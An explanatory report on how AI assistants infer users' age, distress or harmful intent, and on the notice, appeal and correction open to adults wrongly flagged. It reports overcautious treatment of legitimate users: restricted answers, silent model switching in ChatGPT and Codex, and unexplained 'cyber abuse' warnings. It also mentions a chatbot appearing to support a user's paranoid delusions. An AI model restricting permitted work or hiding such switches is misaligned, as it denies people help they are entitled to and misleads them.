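# Notice, appeal and correction when AI assistants infer who their users are

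## What do AI assistants infer about their users, and what does it mean to contest it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to continue a piece of writing. The answer a person gets depends on what she asks and, increasingly, on an estimate of who she is. Companies that run these services may try to work out whether a user is under 18, is in distress or is making a request that serves a harmful purpose. They may then restrict the service, attach a warning or send the message to a different model. The language model also adjusts its answers to the user, sometimes in response to cues that nobody instructed it to use.

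An inferred attribute is something a system concludes about a user that the user did not state. Many inferred attributes are harmless, such as a guess that someone wants metric units. Problems arise when the conclusion is wrong, or right but unwelcome, and leads to adverse treatment, meaning a restriction, a weaker model, a warning or a worse answer. Lawyers and computer scientists have spent years on what a person may demand after a bank or an employer decides against her, but the question is newer for chatbots.

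### Statements, memories and inferences

A user who types "I teach kindergarten and have 25 pupils" has stated a fact about themselves. If the assistant saves that fact and uses it a month later to plan a lesson, the saved fact is a memory. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* gives a similar example of a kindergarten teacher with 25 students who likes 50-minute lessons.

An inference goes beyond what the user wrote. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks ChatGPT to help with a short email requesting sick leave. She has not described her job, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a model that has learned how workplaces run and how people write to their bosses can plausibly guess all three. The paper describes this as two hops, in which the system first extracts facts from the messages and then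 derives further attributes from them using general knowledge about the world.

In real products, it can be hard to separate what users said from what the assistant inferred. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. Just over half contained psychological insights about the user. Some users presumably said outright that they were anxious or ambitious, and Dash could trace 84% of the memories directly to what users had written. The other 16% had a looser basis but appear in the same list as the facts.

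A user who wants to contest a memory can compare it with what she recalls typing. An inference can be harder to contest because there may be no single sentence of hers to check. The assistant may have drawn it from a pattern across many sentences and some general knowledge about people who write that way.

### Where an inference can sit

An inference about a user can attach to a whole account, a single message, a stored profile or the internal workings of the model. What the user loses and her chance of finding out depend on which of these it is. In every case, she can't see the answer somebody else would have got to the same question, so a cautious or simplified reply looks like the assistant's normal manner.

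ChatGPT's age prediction is an example of a label on the account. It uses a classifier to estimate whether the account belongs to someone under 18. A classifier is a model that sorts accounts or messages into categories, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals may include general topics of conversation, the times of day at which a person uses the service and the age of the account, and the result can override the birth date the user gave at sign-up. If the account is labelled as a teen's, content safeguards and limits on some features apply in every conversation. This kind of label is also the easiest to discover, because the age category appears in the account settings and OpenAI sends an email and a prompt when an updated prediction moves an adult's account into the teen version. A user who misses both messages may notice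 only that the assistant has become more cautious.

A judgement about a single message is more fleeting. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends the parts of a conversation that show signs of acute distress to particular models instead of the one the user selected. The company intends this as help, and for somebody in crisis it may well be. A user whom the classifier has misread gets an answer from a model she did not choose, in a tone that does not fit. Judgements about misuse can bring a warning or a refusal instead. In a September 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that switching between models happens message by message, that it is temporary, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask. A user therefore has to suspect a switch before she would know to ask, and by the next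 message the original model may be back, which leaves her little evidence of the switch.

Stored user profiles developed from assistants' memory features. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes a background process that draws on many conversations to write and update a description of the user without being asked. Users can read and correct a summary of that description. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that the page does not display individually. The panel that lists the sources behind a response may not show every factor either.

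A wrong profile usually does a little harm each time it is used, but over a long period. A user wrongly profiled as a beginner gets beginner's explanations for months. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* contrasts a wrong fact that the user stated, which she can find and delete in seconds, with a wrong assumption that the system made quietly. Switching memory off does not clear information held elsewhere, since OpenAI makes limited use of context for safety in rare high-risk situations, separately from the personalisation settings.

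Last, a language model itself turns a conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its reply from them. These activations may contain information about the user that no classifier produced and no database holds. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five models pairs of conversations that differed only in cues such as slang or a cultural reference, and never stated anyone's age, race or gender. The models recommended different films for many of the groups tested, and in the clearest cases a difference in the activations tracked the size of the change. Inferences about users can also have more serious effects. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that refusals depend partly on the intent that a model attributes to the user.

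Researchers can often predict a user's age or education from a model's activations with high accuracy, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows, for one well-known set of such results, that the wording of the conversation predicts the same attributes almost as well. High accuracy therefore does not establish that the model has formed a representation of its user, though it does not rule this out. Better evidence comes from experiments by Yan's and Holmov's groups, in which altering the activations changed the model's answers. Whatever the explanation, the user has no mechanism to see the signal, contest it or opt out of it, as Yan and colleagues point out, and the provider probably keeps no record of it that she could request.

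### A false positive

Suppose a 30-year-old secondary school teacher asks an assistant about school homework most evenings. She asks how to set out a proof about triangles, what a good answer to an essay question looks like, and why a pupil's chemistry equation will not balance. An age classifier wrongly labels her a teenager, which makes her a false positive, and the service restricts her account.

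The classifier may not have malfunctioned, even if its label is wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates two ways in which a decision can be wrong. Let x stand for what the provider can observe about an account, p(x) for the true probability that an account with those features belongs to a minor, and τ for the threshold above which the provider applies the label. A decision is epistemically correct if it applies the label exactly when p(x) is greater than τ. It is normatively correct if it matches the fact the provider cares about, here whether the person is under 18.

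Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 accounts with homework questions in the evening belong to minors, and that the threshold is 0.9. By its own rule, the provider should label all 100 as minors' accounts. Every label would be epistemically correct, but five would be normatively wrong, including the teacher's. If the model had overestimated p(x), or the service had recorded the wrong time zone and mistaken her lunch breaks for evenings, an audit might find the fault. When there is no such fault, a reviewer who asks only whether the classifier worked as intended will reject her complaint, while one who asks how old she is will not.

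### Six remedies

The teacher might want several things from the provider, and everyday words such as "appeal" or "transparency" tend not to distinguish between them.

| Remedy | Meaning | In the teacher's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Telling a person that a system made or acted on an inference | A message says that the service now treats her account as a minor's |
| Explanation | Telling a person why the system reached its result | The provider says that homework topics and evening use raised her score |
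| Recourse | A way for a person to change her situation so that a future decision comes out differently | She stops asking about homework in the evening, and the next prediction puts her over 18 |
| Contestation | A challenge to a past decision on the ground that it was wrong | She objects that she is 30 and asks the provider to reverse the decision |
| Correction | Withdrawing or revising a wrong inference everywhere it is used | The label goes, and so does a line in her profile that describes her as a pupil |
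| Restriction | Leaving an inference in place but limiting who may use it and for what | The estimate still governs content safeguards, but advertisers and outside apps cannot use it |

People most often confuse recourse with contestation, partly because computer scientists have written far more about recourse. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) describes recourse as a person's ability to change a model's predictions. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) breaks it into two questions a rejected loan applicant would ask: why did the bank turn me down, and what can I do to get the loan in future? Recourse works well enough for loans because an applicant who pays off her debts changes the prediction and also becomes a better risk, so she and the bank both gain.

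Such advice is close to absurd for the teacher, who was an adult all along and could change only the habits that come with doing her job. It would also show a 15-year-old how to pass for an adult. Freiesleben and colleagues write that recourse assumes the decision is valid, whereas contestability (the condition of being open to challenge) presumes that it may be incorrect. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse concerns a future decision and assumes the two sides are cooperating, while contestation concerns a past decision and is adversarial, since the provider may have reasons to prefer that nobody finds the error.

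Huang and Grote distinguish the amount of evidence that should trigger a review from the larger amount that should overturn the decision. A school email address might be enough for someone to review the teacher's account, while a passport should be enough to overturn the decision that she is a teenager. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) holds that contestability requires, beyond an explanation, ways for people to contest a decision and processes for reviewing it. A provider that told the teacher exactly why it took her for a teenager but gave her no way to reply would not meet this requirement.

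Age verification by identity document or facial scan does not fit neatly under either heading. It can get the restriction lifted, as she wants, but it replaces the old estimate with a new measurement, and nobody has to consider whether or why the old estimate was wrong.

Correction and restriction address different complaints. Some of the ChatGPT users whom Monteiro and colleagues interviewed wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed, while others accepted an accurate inference but wanted to limit who else could use it. The teacher might want such a limit on a correct guess that she is thinking of leaving her job. Correction is also harder, because an inference can exist in more than one place. Removing the label from her account does not change the profile, and neither step affects what the model infers from the question about triangles she asks tomorrow evening. Some controls do less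 than their names suggest. The "Don't mention this again" option in ChatGPT's memory reduces future references to a piece of information, but OpenAI notes that it does not delete the original source.

She can prove her age, which makes it an easy case in one respect. Suppose she asks how to recognise self-harm in a pupil, and a classifier flags the message as a sign of her own distress. Or she asks how students get round the school's web filter, and a classifier flags an intention to do the same. She has no document to prove that she felt fine at the time, and someone who did mean harm would deny it in much the same words. Telling her what triggered the classifier might also show an attacker what to rephrase. Which of these remedies does the provider owe her when it gets her age wrong, and does the answer change when the inference concerns her distress or her intent?

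## What happens when ChatGPT takes an adult for a teenager?

OpenAI offers the teacher something close to two of the six remedies. It notifies her that her account has moved to the teen version of ChatGPT, and she can lift the restrictions by proving her age. It does not tell her why the system took her for a teenager.

OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction on 16 September 2025, after a wave of news stories and lawsuits about chatbots and teenage suicides. According to BrainAI Pro's *Building Towards Age Prediction* (2025), a summary of the announcement, ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience whenever it was unsure of a user's age, and adults could prove their age to unlock the rest. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI's admission that this was "a privacy compromise for adults", which the company considered worthwhile.

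OpenAI began rolling out age prediction to consumer accounts on 20 January 2026, with the EU due to follow some weeks later. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which combines the existing restrictions with study tools and tighter limits on how much the chatbot may act like a friend. OpenAI automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The company expected to finish the rollout within two weeks (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026), although Australia had to wait until 8 September (MacRumors, *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts*, 2026).

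### What happens to the teacher's account

Even if the teacher gave her real date of birth when she signed up and has used the adult version for a year, her account can still be moved into the teen version, because OpenAI updates its predictions over time. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the user's stated age as only one of several signals. Her birth date presumably carries some weight, but her evenings of homework questions can outweigh it.

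When the email and the prompt arrive, she can start verifying her age. Her settings show her new age category, but she cannot edit her date of birth there. This is reasonable enough, since a 15-year-old could otherwise be classified as an adult by entering a different year.

According to OpenAI, the teen version handles several kinds of content more cautiously, including graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role-play, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. A teenager cannot turn this filter off. The account stays active. It shows no advertisements, which some misclassified adults may prefer.

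Most of that list will rarely affect a teacher who uses ChatGPT to prepare lessons, but the study features are more likely to. When a user seems to want an assignment done for them, ChatGPT for Teens shows a homework reminder that steers them towards Study Mode, which tutors through hints and questions. If the teacher asks for a model answer to an essay question so that she can mark 30 attempts at it, the system may well mistake her for a pupil trying to cheat.

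The reminder probably delays her by only a few seconds. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for children, gave 40 homework assignments to each of two teen accounts. With Study Mode off, the reminder appeared in 91% of the runs, and ChatGPT then completed the assignment every time. Being taken for a teenager could affect her more when she asks how to recognise self-harm in a pupil. Self-harm is one of the areas in which OpenAI applies extra protections for minors, and an answer written for a worried 15-year-old is of limited use to the adult responsible for the pupil.

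As OpenAI describes them, neither the email nor the settings entry identifies which signals counted in her case. The help page gives examples of signals the system may use, and she can guess that homework and evening use led to the classification, but she could just as easily blame the age of her account. She also does not learn how confident the system was or where OpenAI has set the threshold. Without this information, she cannot tell whether the classifier made a mistake by its own standards or applied a sound rule to an unusual adult.

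### The way back

To leave the teen version, the teacher opens the verification page, and OpenAI sends her to Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on her country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only her date of birth or an estimate of her age. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections, sometimes after a short delay, and OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account.

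That exemption matters to her because, without it, the next few evenings of homework questions could lead ChatGPT to take her for a teenager again. OpenAI describes no other way to opt out of age prediction, so a user who dislikes having her age estimated from her habits must show her face or her passport to another company to stop it.

In January OpenAI promised that adults mistakenly placed in the teen version would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. But according to its help page as of late November 2026, verification is not available to every account. Because of a fault in the mobile apps, some people see a "Verify age" option they cannot use, and OpenAI advises them to sign in through a web browser and see whether Persona's process opens.

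OpenAI tells adults like the teacher, whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version, that they can verify their age at any time. It tells everyone else to check whether the option is available. The promise of an email and a prompt also applies to accounts that have been moved, so an adult who opens a new account and is placed in the teen version straight away may get neither the notice nor the option to verify.

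Anyone who cannot or will not use Persona can email OpenAI with questions or to object to how it uses data for age prediction. The help page sets no deadline for a reply. It also does not say who reviews objections, what evidence might persuade them or whether a successful objection would change the account's category.

OpenAI is more careful when it removes protections than when it adds them. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes about a week's warning before a teen account becomes an adult one, with a reminder near the date and a message to any linked parent. A user who is still under 18 can start age verification before the change, or select "I'm under 18" when it happens. Parents can't verify on a teenager's behalf, even if they know the date is wrong. OpenAI describes no such waiting period for the teacher, who is told about her move when it happens. The difference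 makes sense if a few days without protection can harm a child more than a few days of unnecessary protection can harm an adult. But a week's warning would have let her prove her age before she lost anything, and there seems to be little danger in giving that warning to an account that has been in the adult version for a year. The danger would be greater if the account's owner really were 14, and OpenAI can't tell in advance which accounts those are.

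### How often is the prediction wrong?

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adult subscribers who were put in the teen version. It quotes Reddit users who objected more to proving their age with a selfie than to the restrictions. One called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for one. These complaints show that the error happens and why people mind it, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because adults whom ChatGPT classifies correctly have no reason to complain.

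OpenAI concedes that age prediction is imperfect, but it gives no error rate in its January and August announcements or on its help page. The best-known figure, from a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026, is for the opposite error. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, relays the Journal's finding that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The figure alarmed people inside OpenAI because the company was planning an "adult mode", since postponed, that would produce erotic text. The Decoder cites the 12% alongside an estimate of 100 million weekly users under 18. Multiplying the two gives 12 million misclassified minors, but that is probably too high, since teenagers who give their true age get the teen version whatever the classifier concludes. The rate may also have changed since March.

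Common Sense Media tried to trigger the classifier. Its testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and then behaved like young adolescents, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. During and after school hours, they wrote about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents. Eventually they said they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version or asked the testers to verify their ages.

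A handful of accounts, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, cannot establish an error rate. The classifier also uses account activity over time, and it may need more than a week to classify a user. Fowler (2026) replies in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that a week is a long time for a child to go without the protections. This seems fair, particularly once the child has stated her age.

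Oddly, ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the user was 13, but the label on the account did not change. This suggests that what the language model picks up from a conversation is separate enough from the label to contradict it. If so, ChatGPT might discuss the teacher's pupils and marking with her as it would with any teacher, while the service still treats her account as a child's. Telling the chatbot that she is 30 may improve the conversation, but OpenAI does not list it as a way to change the label.

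### Why many of the people flagged may be adults

Even when a classifier is right about most people, many of the users it flags as minors can be adults. Adults outnumber minors, so misclassifying a small percentage of them can still affect a lot of people.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 accounts, 100 belong to minors and 900 to adults. If the classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults (both rates are invented), it flags 90 minors and 45 adults. One in three of the 135 people it flags is an adult, even though it classifies 95% of adults correctly.

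In general, let m be the share of accounts that belong to minors, s the share of minors whom the classifier catches, and f the share of adults whom it wrongly flags. The proportion of flagged accounts that belong to adults is then

f(1 − m) / [s·m + f(1 − m)].

With m = 0.1, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, this comes to 0.045 / 0.135, or one third.

The answer depends heavily on m, and the relevant m may be smaller than it looks. Teenagers who give their true age at sign-up are already in the teen version, so the classifier matters mainly for accounts whose owners say they are adults, where minors should be rarer. If only 20 of those 1,000 accounts belong to minors, a classifier with the same error rates catches 18 of them and flags 49 adults, so adults make up 73% of the people flagged.

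The reported 12% gives only one of the two rates needed to work out what share of the users ChatGPT flags as minors are adults. It implies that s is about 0.88, so with 100 minors in 1,000 accounts, the classifier would catch 88 of them. If it also flagged 1% of adults, 9 of the 97 people flagged would be adults, and a reviewer could reasonably start out sceptical of the teacher's claim. If it flagged 10% of adults, 90 of the 178 people flagged would be adults, slightly more than half. Both rates are compatible with everything that OpenAI has published and the newspapers have reported.

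OpenAI can choose how to divide the errors between minors and adults by moving the threshold. The table continues the example with 100 minors and 900 adults, again with invented rates.

| Threshold | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults among those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 70 | 30 | 9 | 11% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| Low | 97 | 3 | 108 | 53% |

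Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 20 more minors and flags 36 more adults, a little under two adults for each minor. Lowering it again catches seven more minors and flags 63 more adults, or nine for each minor. Moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, though a better classifier could reduce both.

Whether it is worth mislabelling nine adults to catch one minor depends on how bad each error is. If a provider considers a missed minor k times as bad as a mislabelled adult, it minimises total harm by flagging an account whenever p(x), the probability that the account belongs to a minor, is greater than 1/(1 + k). If k is 9, the threshold is 0.1, and the provider should flag even some accounts that are almost 90% likely to belong to adults. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about a user's age, which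 suggests a similarly low threshold, but it has not published a number.

There is a decent argument for such a policy. The teacher loses some time and gets less candid answers from the chatbot, while a 13-year-old in the adult version may lose protections against material on self-harm or eating disorders. However, the argument assumes that the adult's loss is small, which depends largely on how easily she can get the restriction lifted. If she can restore her account in two minutes, it is a minor nuisance. But the restriction may last indefinitely for someone whose account is not eligible for verification, or who has no suitable document and doesn't want to scan her face. Her loss is larger, so k is smaller and the threshold that suits her is higher. A provider that justifies a low threshold by pointing to an easy remedy therefore has to make sure that the people it flags can use it.

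Fowler wants OpenAI either to identify teenagers much faster or to require stronger age checks before it gives people access. A faster decision would rest on less evidence, which tends to mean misclassifying more adults or missing more teenagers. Stronger checks for everybody would catch most of the 10 missed minors in the original example, if they worked. But all 900 adults would then have to prove their age, whereas the classifier sends only 45 of them to Persona. People who distrust identity checks have some reason to prefer an inference that is occasionally wrong, even if they dislike having their age inferred.

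### Instagram and YouTube

Instagram used a similar arrangement before ChatGPT did. In 2025 it began testing a system in the United States that automatically places suspected teenagers in teen accounts, and it later extended the system to Canada, Australia, the UK and other countries. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) announced in May that the system would also come to Instagram in the EU and Brazil and to Facebook in the United States. On 9 November 2026 Meta extended it to Instagram users worldwide. Holt's *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta will also use the technology more on Facebook and Threads.

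Instagram, like ChatGPT, can treat a user as a teenager even when the profile gives an adult birthday, but its evidence is more public. According to Ruchica S, in *Instagram's AI Thinks You're a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?*, the system can look for references to birthdays and school grades in bios, posts, captions and comments, and Meta has also described using general visual clues in photos and videos. A teacher's posts about her ninth-graders could resemble these clues. If Instagram took her for a teenager, she could reread her posts and guess why, which is harder to do when the evidence is a pattern of evening use.

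Instagram moves flagged users to Teen Accounts, which are private by default, accept direct messages only from people the user follows or is already connected with, and show less sensitive content. Users can review the decision and appeal in the app by sending a selfie or an identity document to Yoti, another age-checking company, according to Particle News. Ruchica S advises people to start with the in-app notice or, if they didn't receive one, to report the problem through the in-app support hub. Correcting a birthday is a separate process that doesn't help users whose listed birthday was already right.

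Meta treats suspected children under 13 more severely. It deactivates the account, and the owner must prove their age to prevent its deletion. An adult mistakenly placed in this group loses access to her photographs and contacts until she proves her age. The reasoning about thresholds above implies that Meta should require much stronger evidence to deactivate an account than to restrict one. Meta does not say in its statement whether it does.

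Since 2025, YouTube has inferred the age of account owners who have not verified it. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that YouTube's system has wrongly caught "countless" adults, who can restore their access, but that word does not show how often the system errs. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* groups the two systems together, since both infer age from behaviour, and refers to ChatGPT's check by Persona as an appeals process. That description is generous, because Persona can establish that the teacher is 30 but does not examine the mistaken prediction, and the next adult with the same habits may get the same result.

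Meta's figures do not help users judge how far to trust the label either. The company reports that it placed millions of accounts in Teen Account protections in the first four countries, but not how many belonged to adults or how many of those adults got the protections removed.

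## What happens when an assistant suspects distress or misuse?

An age label stays on an account until OpenAI removes it. When OpenAI judges that a user is distressed, it mainly changes which model replies, so the judgement may affect only one message. In serious cases, it may also alert another person. When OpenAI suspects someone of using its coding tool to attack computer systems, it may delay the request, block it or send it to a weaker model.

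### A different model replies

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan for the router to send distressed users' messages to slower reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, which work through a problem before they answer. In the company's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted attempts to get round them.

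The plan followed several deaths linked to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* mentions a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT appeared to support his paranoid delusions. Reasoning models did much better on Spiral-Bench, a test of whether chatbots reinforce dangerous beliefs. This gives some support to OpenAI's choice of model, but The Decoder noted that it was not yet clear whether the routing itself would help.

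By the end of the month the trigger had widened to "sensitive and emotional topics", as Turley put it in the statement that Willison reproduced. Those topics cover much more than acute distress. The Decoder reported on one user's technical tests, in which harmless emotional messages and questions about the model's persona also went to a stricter model. The tests fit Turley's wording, but they can't show how often this happened to other people.

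Paying subscribers objected that they had chosen one model and were getting another. One subscriber quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the model menu "basically UI theater". Users could not turn the routing off, and ChatGPT showed no message when it happened. Displaying the name of the model in use would have solved the second problem, even if OpenAI had good reason to make the routing mandatory.

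OpenAI instead changed which model received these messages. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant, a quicker model, to handle distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, and began sending the messages there. Users would still have to ask to find out which model was active. In February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o, one of the models the complaining subscribers had wanted to keep, which ended that part of the dispute without resolving it. The release notes up to August 2026 announce neither an on-screen notice for routed messages nor a way to opt out.

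A sign of distress in one conversation can now affect ChatGPT's answers in later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited but unspecified time and uses them when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Suppose the teacher asks on Monday how to recognise self-harm in a pupil, and a summary wrongly records that she is the one at risk. If she asks on Thursday about drug doses for a biology lesson, she could get a guarded answer, and nothing in that conversation would explain why.

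However, in OpenAI's internal tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how many unsafe responses remain. It also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. An average of 4.34 could mean many summaries with trivial slips or a smaller number with serious mistakes about the user. OpenAI describes no way for users to read or correct the summaries.

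Since then OpenAI has announced stronger measures against violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises a company post of 30 October, which says that if a user's recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that could be misused. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats. Users will notice that a chat has ended, though they may not notice when another model answers.

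### When OpenAI alerts somebody else

An unnecessarily gentle reply does little damage, but a mistaken message to a user's mother or the police is hard to take back. Mistakes are also likely, because genuine crises are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve a crisis, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest (these figures are again invented). It would flag 999 conversations by mistake, so about 11 in every 12 flags would be false.

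This is presumably why OpenAI has people review conversations before it sends an alert. How well this protection works depends on how much time the reviewers have. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets an adult user nominate one other adult to be notified in a crisis. The nominee has to accept. If the monitoring system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify her contact and encourages her to reach out to that person herself. Trained reviewers then look at the conversation, ideally within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message that includes none of the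 chat.

In *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI guarantees that nobody will review a conversation for this purpose, or alert the user's contact, unless the user has seen the warning. The alert also includes a caution that the system may have misread the conversation. The warning is the best notice OpenAI gives in any of its distress measures because it comes before the harm. However, OpenAI describes no way for the user to tell the reviewers that they are about to make a mistake.

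Teenagers get less say. OpenAI concedes in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it may sometimes alert a parent when there is no real danger, but argues that this is better than staying silent. Alerts are on by default once a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, reviewers may send one over a serious self-harm concern, or when OpenAI bans the teenager's account for conversations about acts of violence. The parent learns what the system detected and how to contact support. The teenager knows from the start that alerts are possible and can unlink the accounts, though the parent will be notified if they do. OpenAI does not mention telling the teenager when it sends an alert, so they may first learn of it from their parent.

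The rules for contacting the authorities have loosened, at least for threats to other people. In September 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI did not automatically notify the police about suicidal users, for privacy reasons. Later that month, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact emergency services, such as when a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

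An attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, drew attention to OpenAI's rules for reporting potential violence to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that an automated system had detected the perpetrator's account in June 2025. The company banned the account after human review but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. Several months before the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria so that it could refer a user to the police even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the same account, and promised to strengthen the criteria further.

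Tumbler Ridge shows how terrible a missed warning can be. More flexible criteria will probably also lead OpenAI to report more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for that figure. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI gave no breakdown either, so nobody outside the company can tell how many referrals proved unfounded. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular reports in early 2027. O'Leary's letter does not mention telling people that OpenAI has reported them.

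Anthropic, which makes Claude, also voluntarily reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). One was from a user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report.

### What went wrong in Codex in February 2026

Codex is OpenAI's tool for writing and running software. If the teacher also looks after her school's homework website, she might ask Codex to find security holes in the site's code. An attacker who had got hold of the code might make the same request.

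When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity, it acknowledged that the same request could serve defence or attack. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 5 February 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". OpenAI said that classifiers would look for signs of suspicious activity and might affect legitimate developers and security professionals while it was still calibrating them. It did not mention that a flagged request might go to an older model.

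A week later, a subscriber complained on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). Codex had suddenly become slower and had a "very different feeling", so they turned on its diagnostic logs, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. The problem came back even after they verified their identity. The log is good evidence of a switch, but it does not show what triggered it or how many others had the same experience.

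OpenAI's announcement explains the false positives, since the company knew at launch that the classifiers would flag some legitimate work, but it doesn't explain why this subscriber wasn't notified. A distressed ChatGPT user could at least ask which model was active, whereas this subscriber found out by reading logs that most people would never open.

According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), by April Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute everything the account sent until the user resolved the matter through trusted access or the measure expired.

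OpenAI went further with its GPT-5.6 models that summer. When a request needs another safety check, Codex displays a message explaining the delay. The user can wait or, if Codex offers one, switch to a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control" and says the message alone does not mean it has found a violation of its rules.

The checks can still spread from one activity to another. After a high volume of requests that the system classifies as risky, OpenAI may temporarily check every request the account makes to certain models, and the effect can carry over between Codex and ChatGPT. If the teacher spends an evening testing the homework website, work on lesson plans could be slower the next day. The period has no fixed end date because new activity can extend it.

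Rerouting also continues. OpenAI currently tells approved security customers that they may see a message that a request has gone to a fallback model. Software that connects directly to OpenAI's specialist cybersecurity models may receive an error code instead. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an entire organisation can temporarily lose access because of suspicious activity if it has not given each user a separate identifier. Anyone who needs access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support. Nine months after launching GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI still said it was calibrating its classifiers.

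### Warning emails and trusted access

Some users receive a warning email about "cyber abuse". One complained on OpenAI's forum that they had used Codex only to make ordinary web pages and a web page editor (horiyuko157, in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*). The email did not explain what had triggered it. A reply directed them to an appeal form but warned that they might not get details of the detection even after a review.

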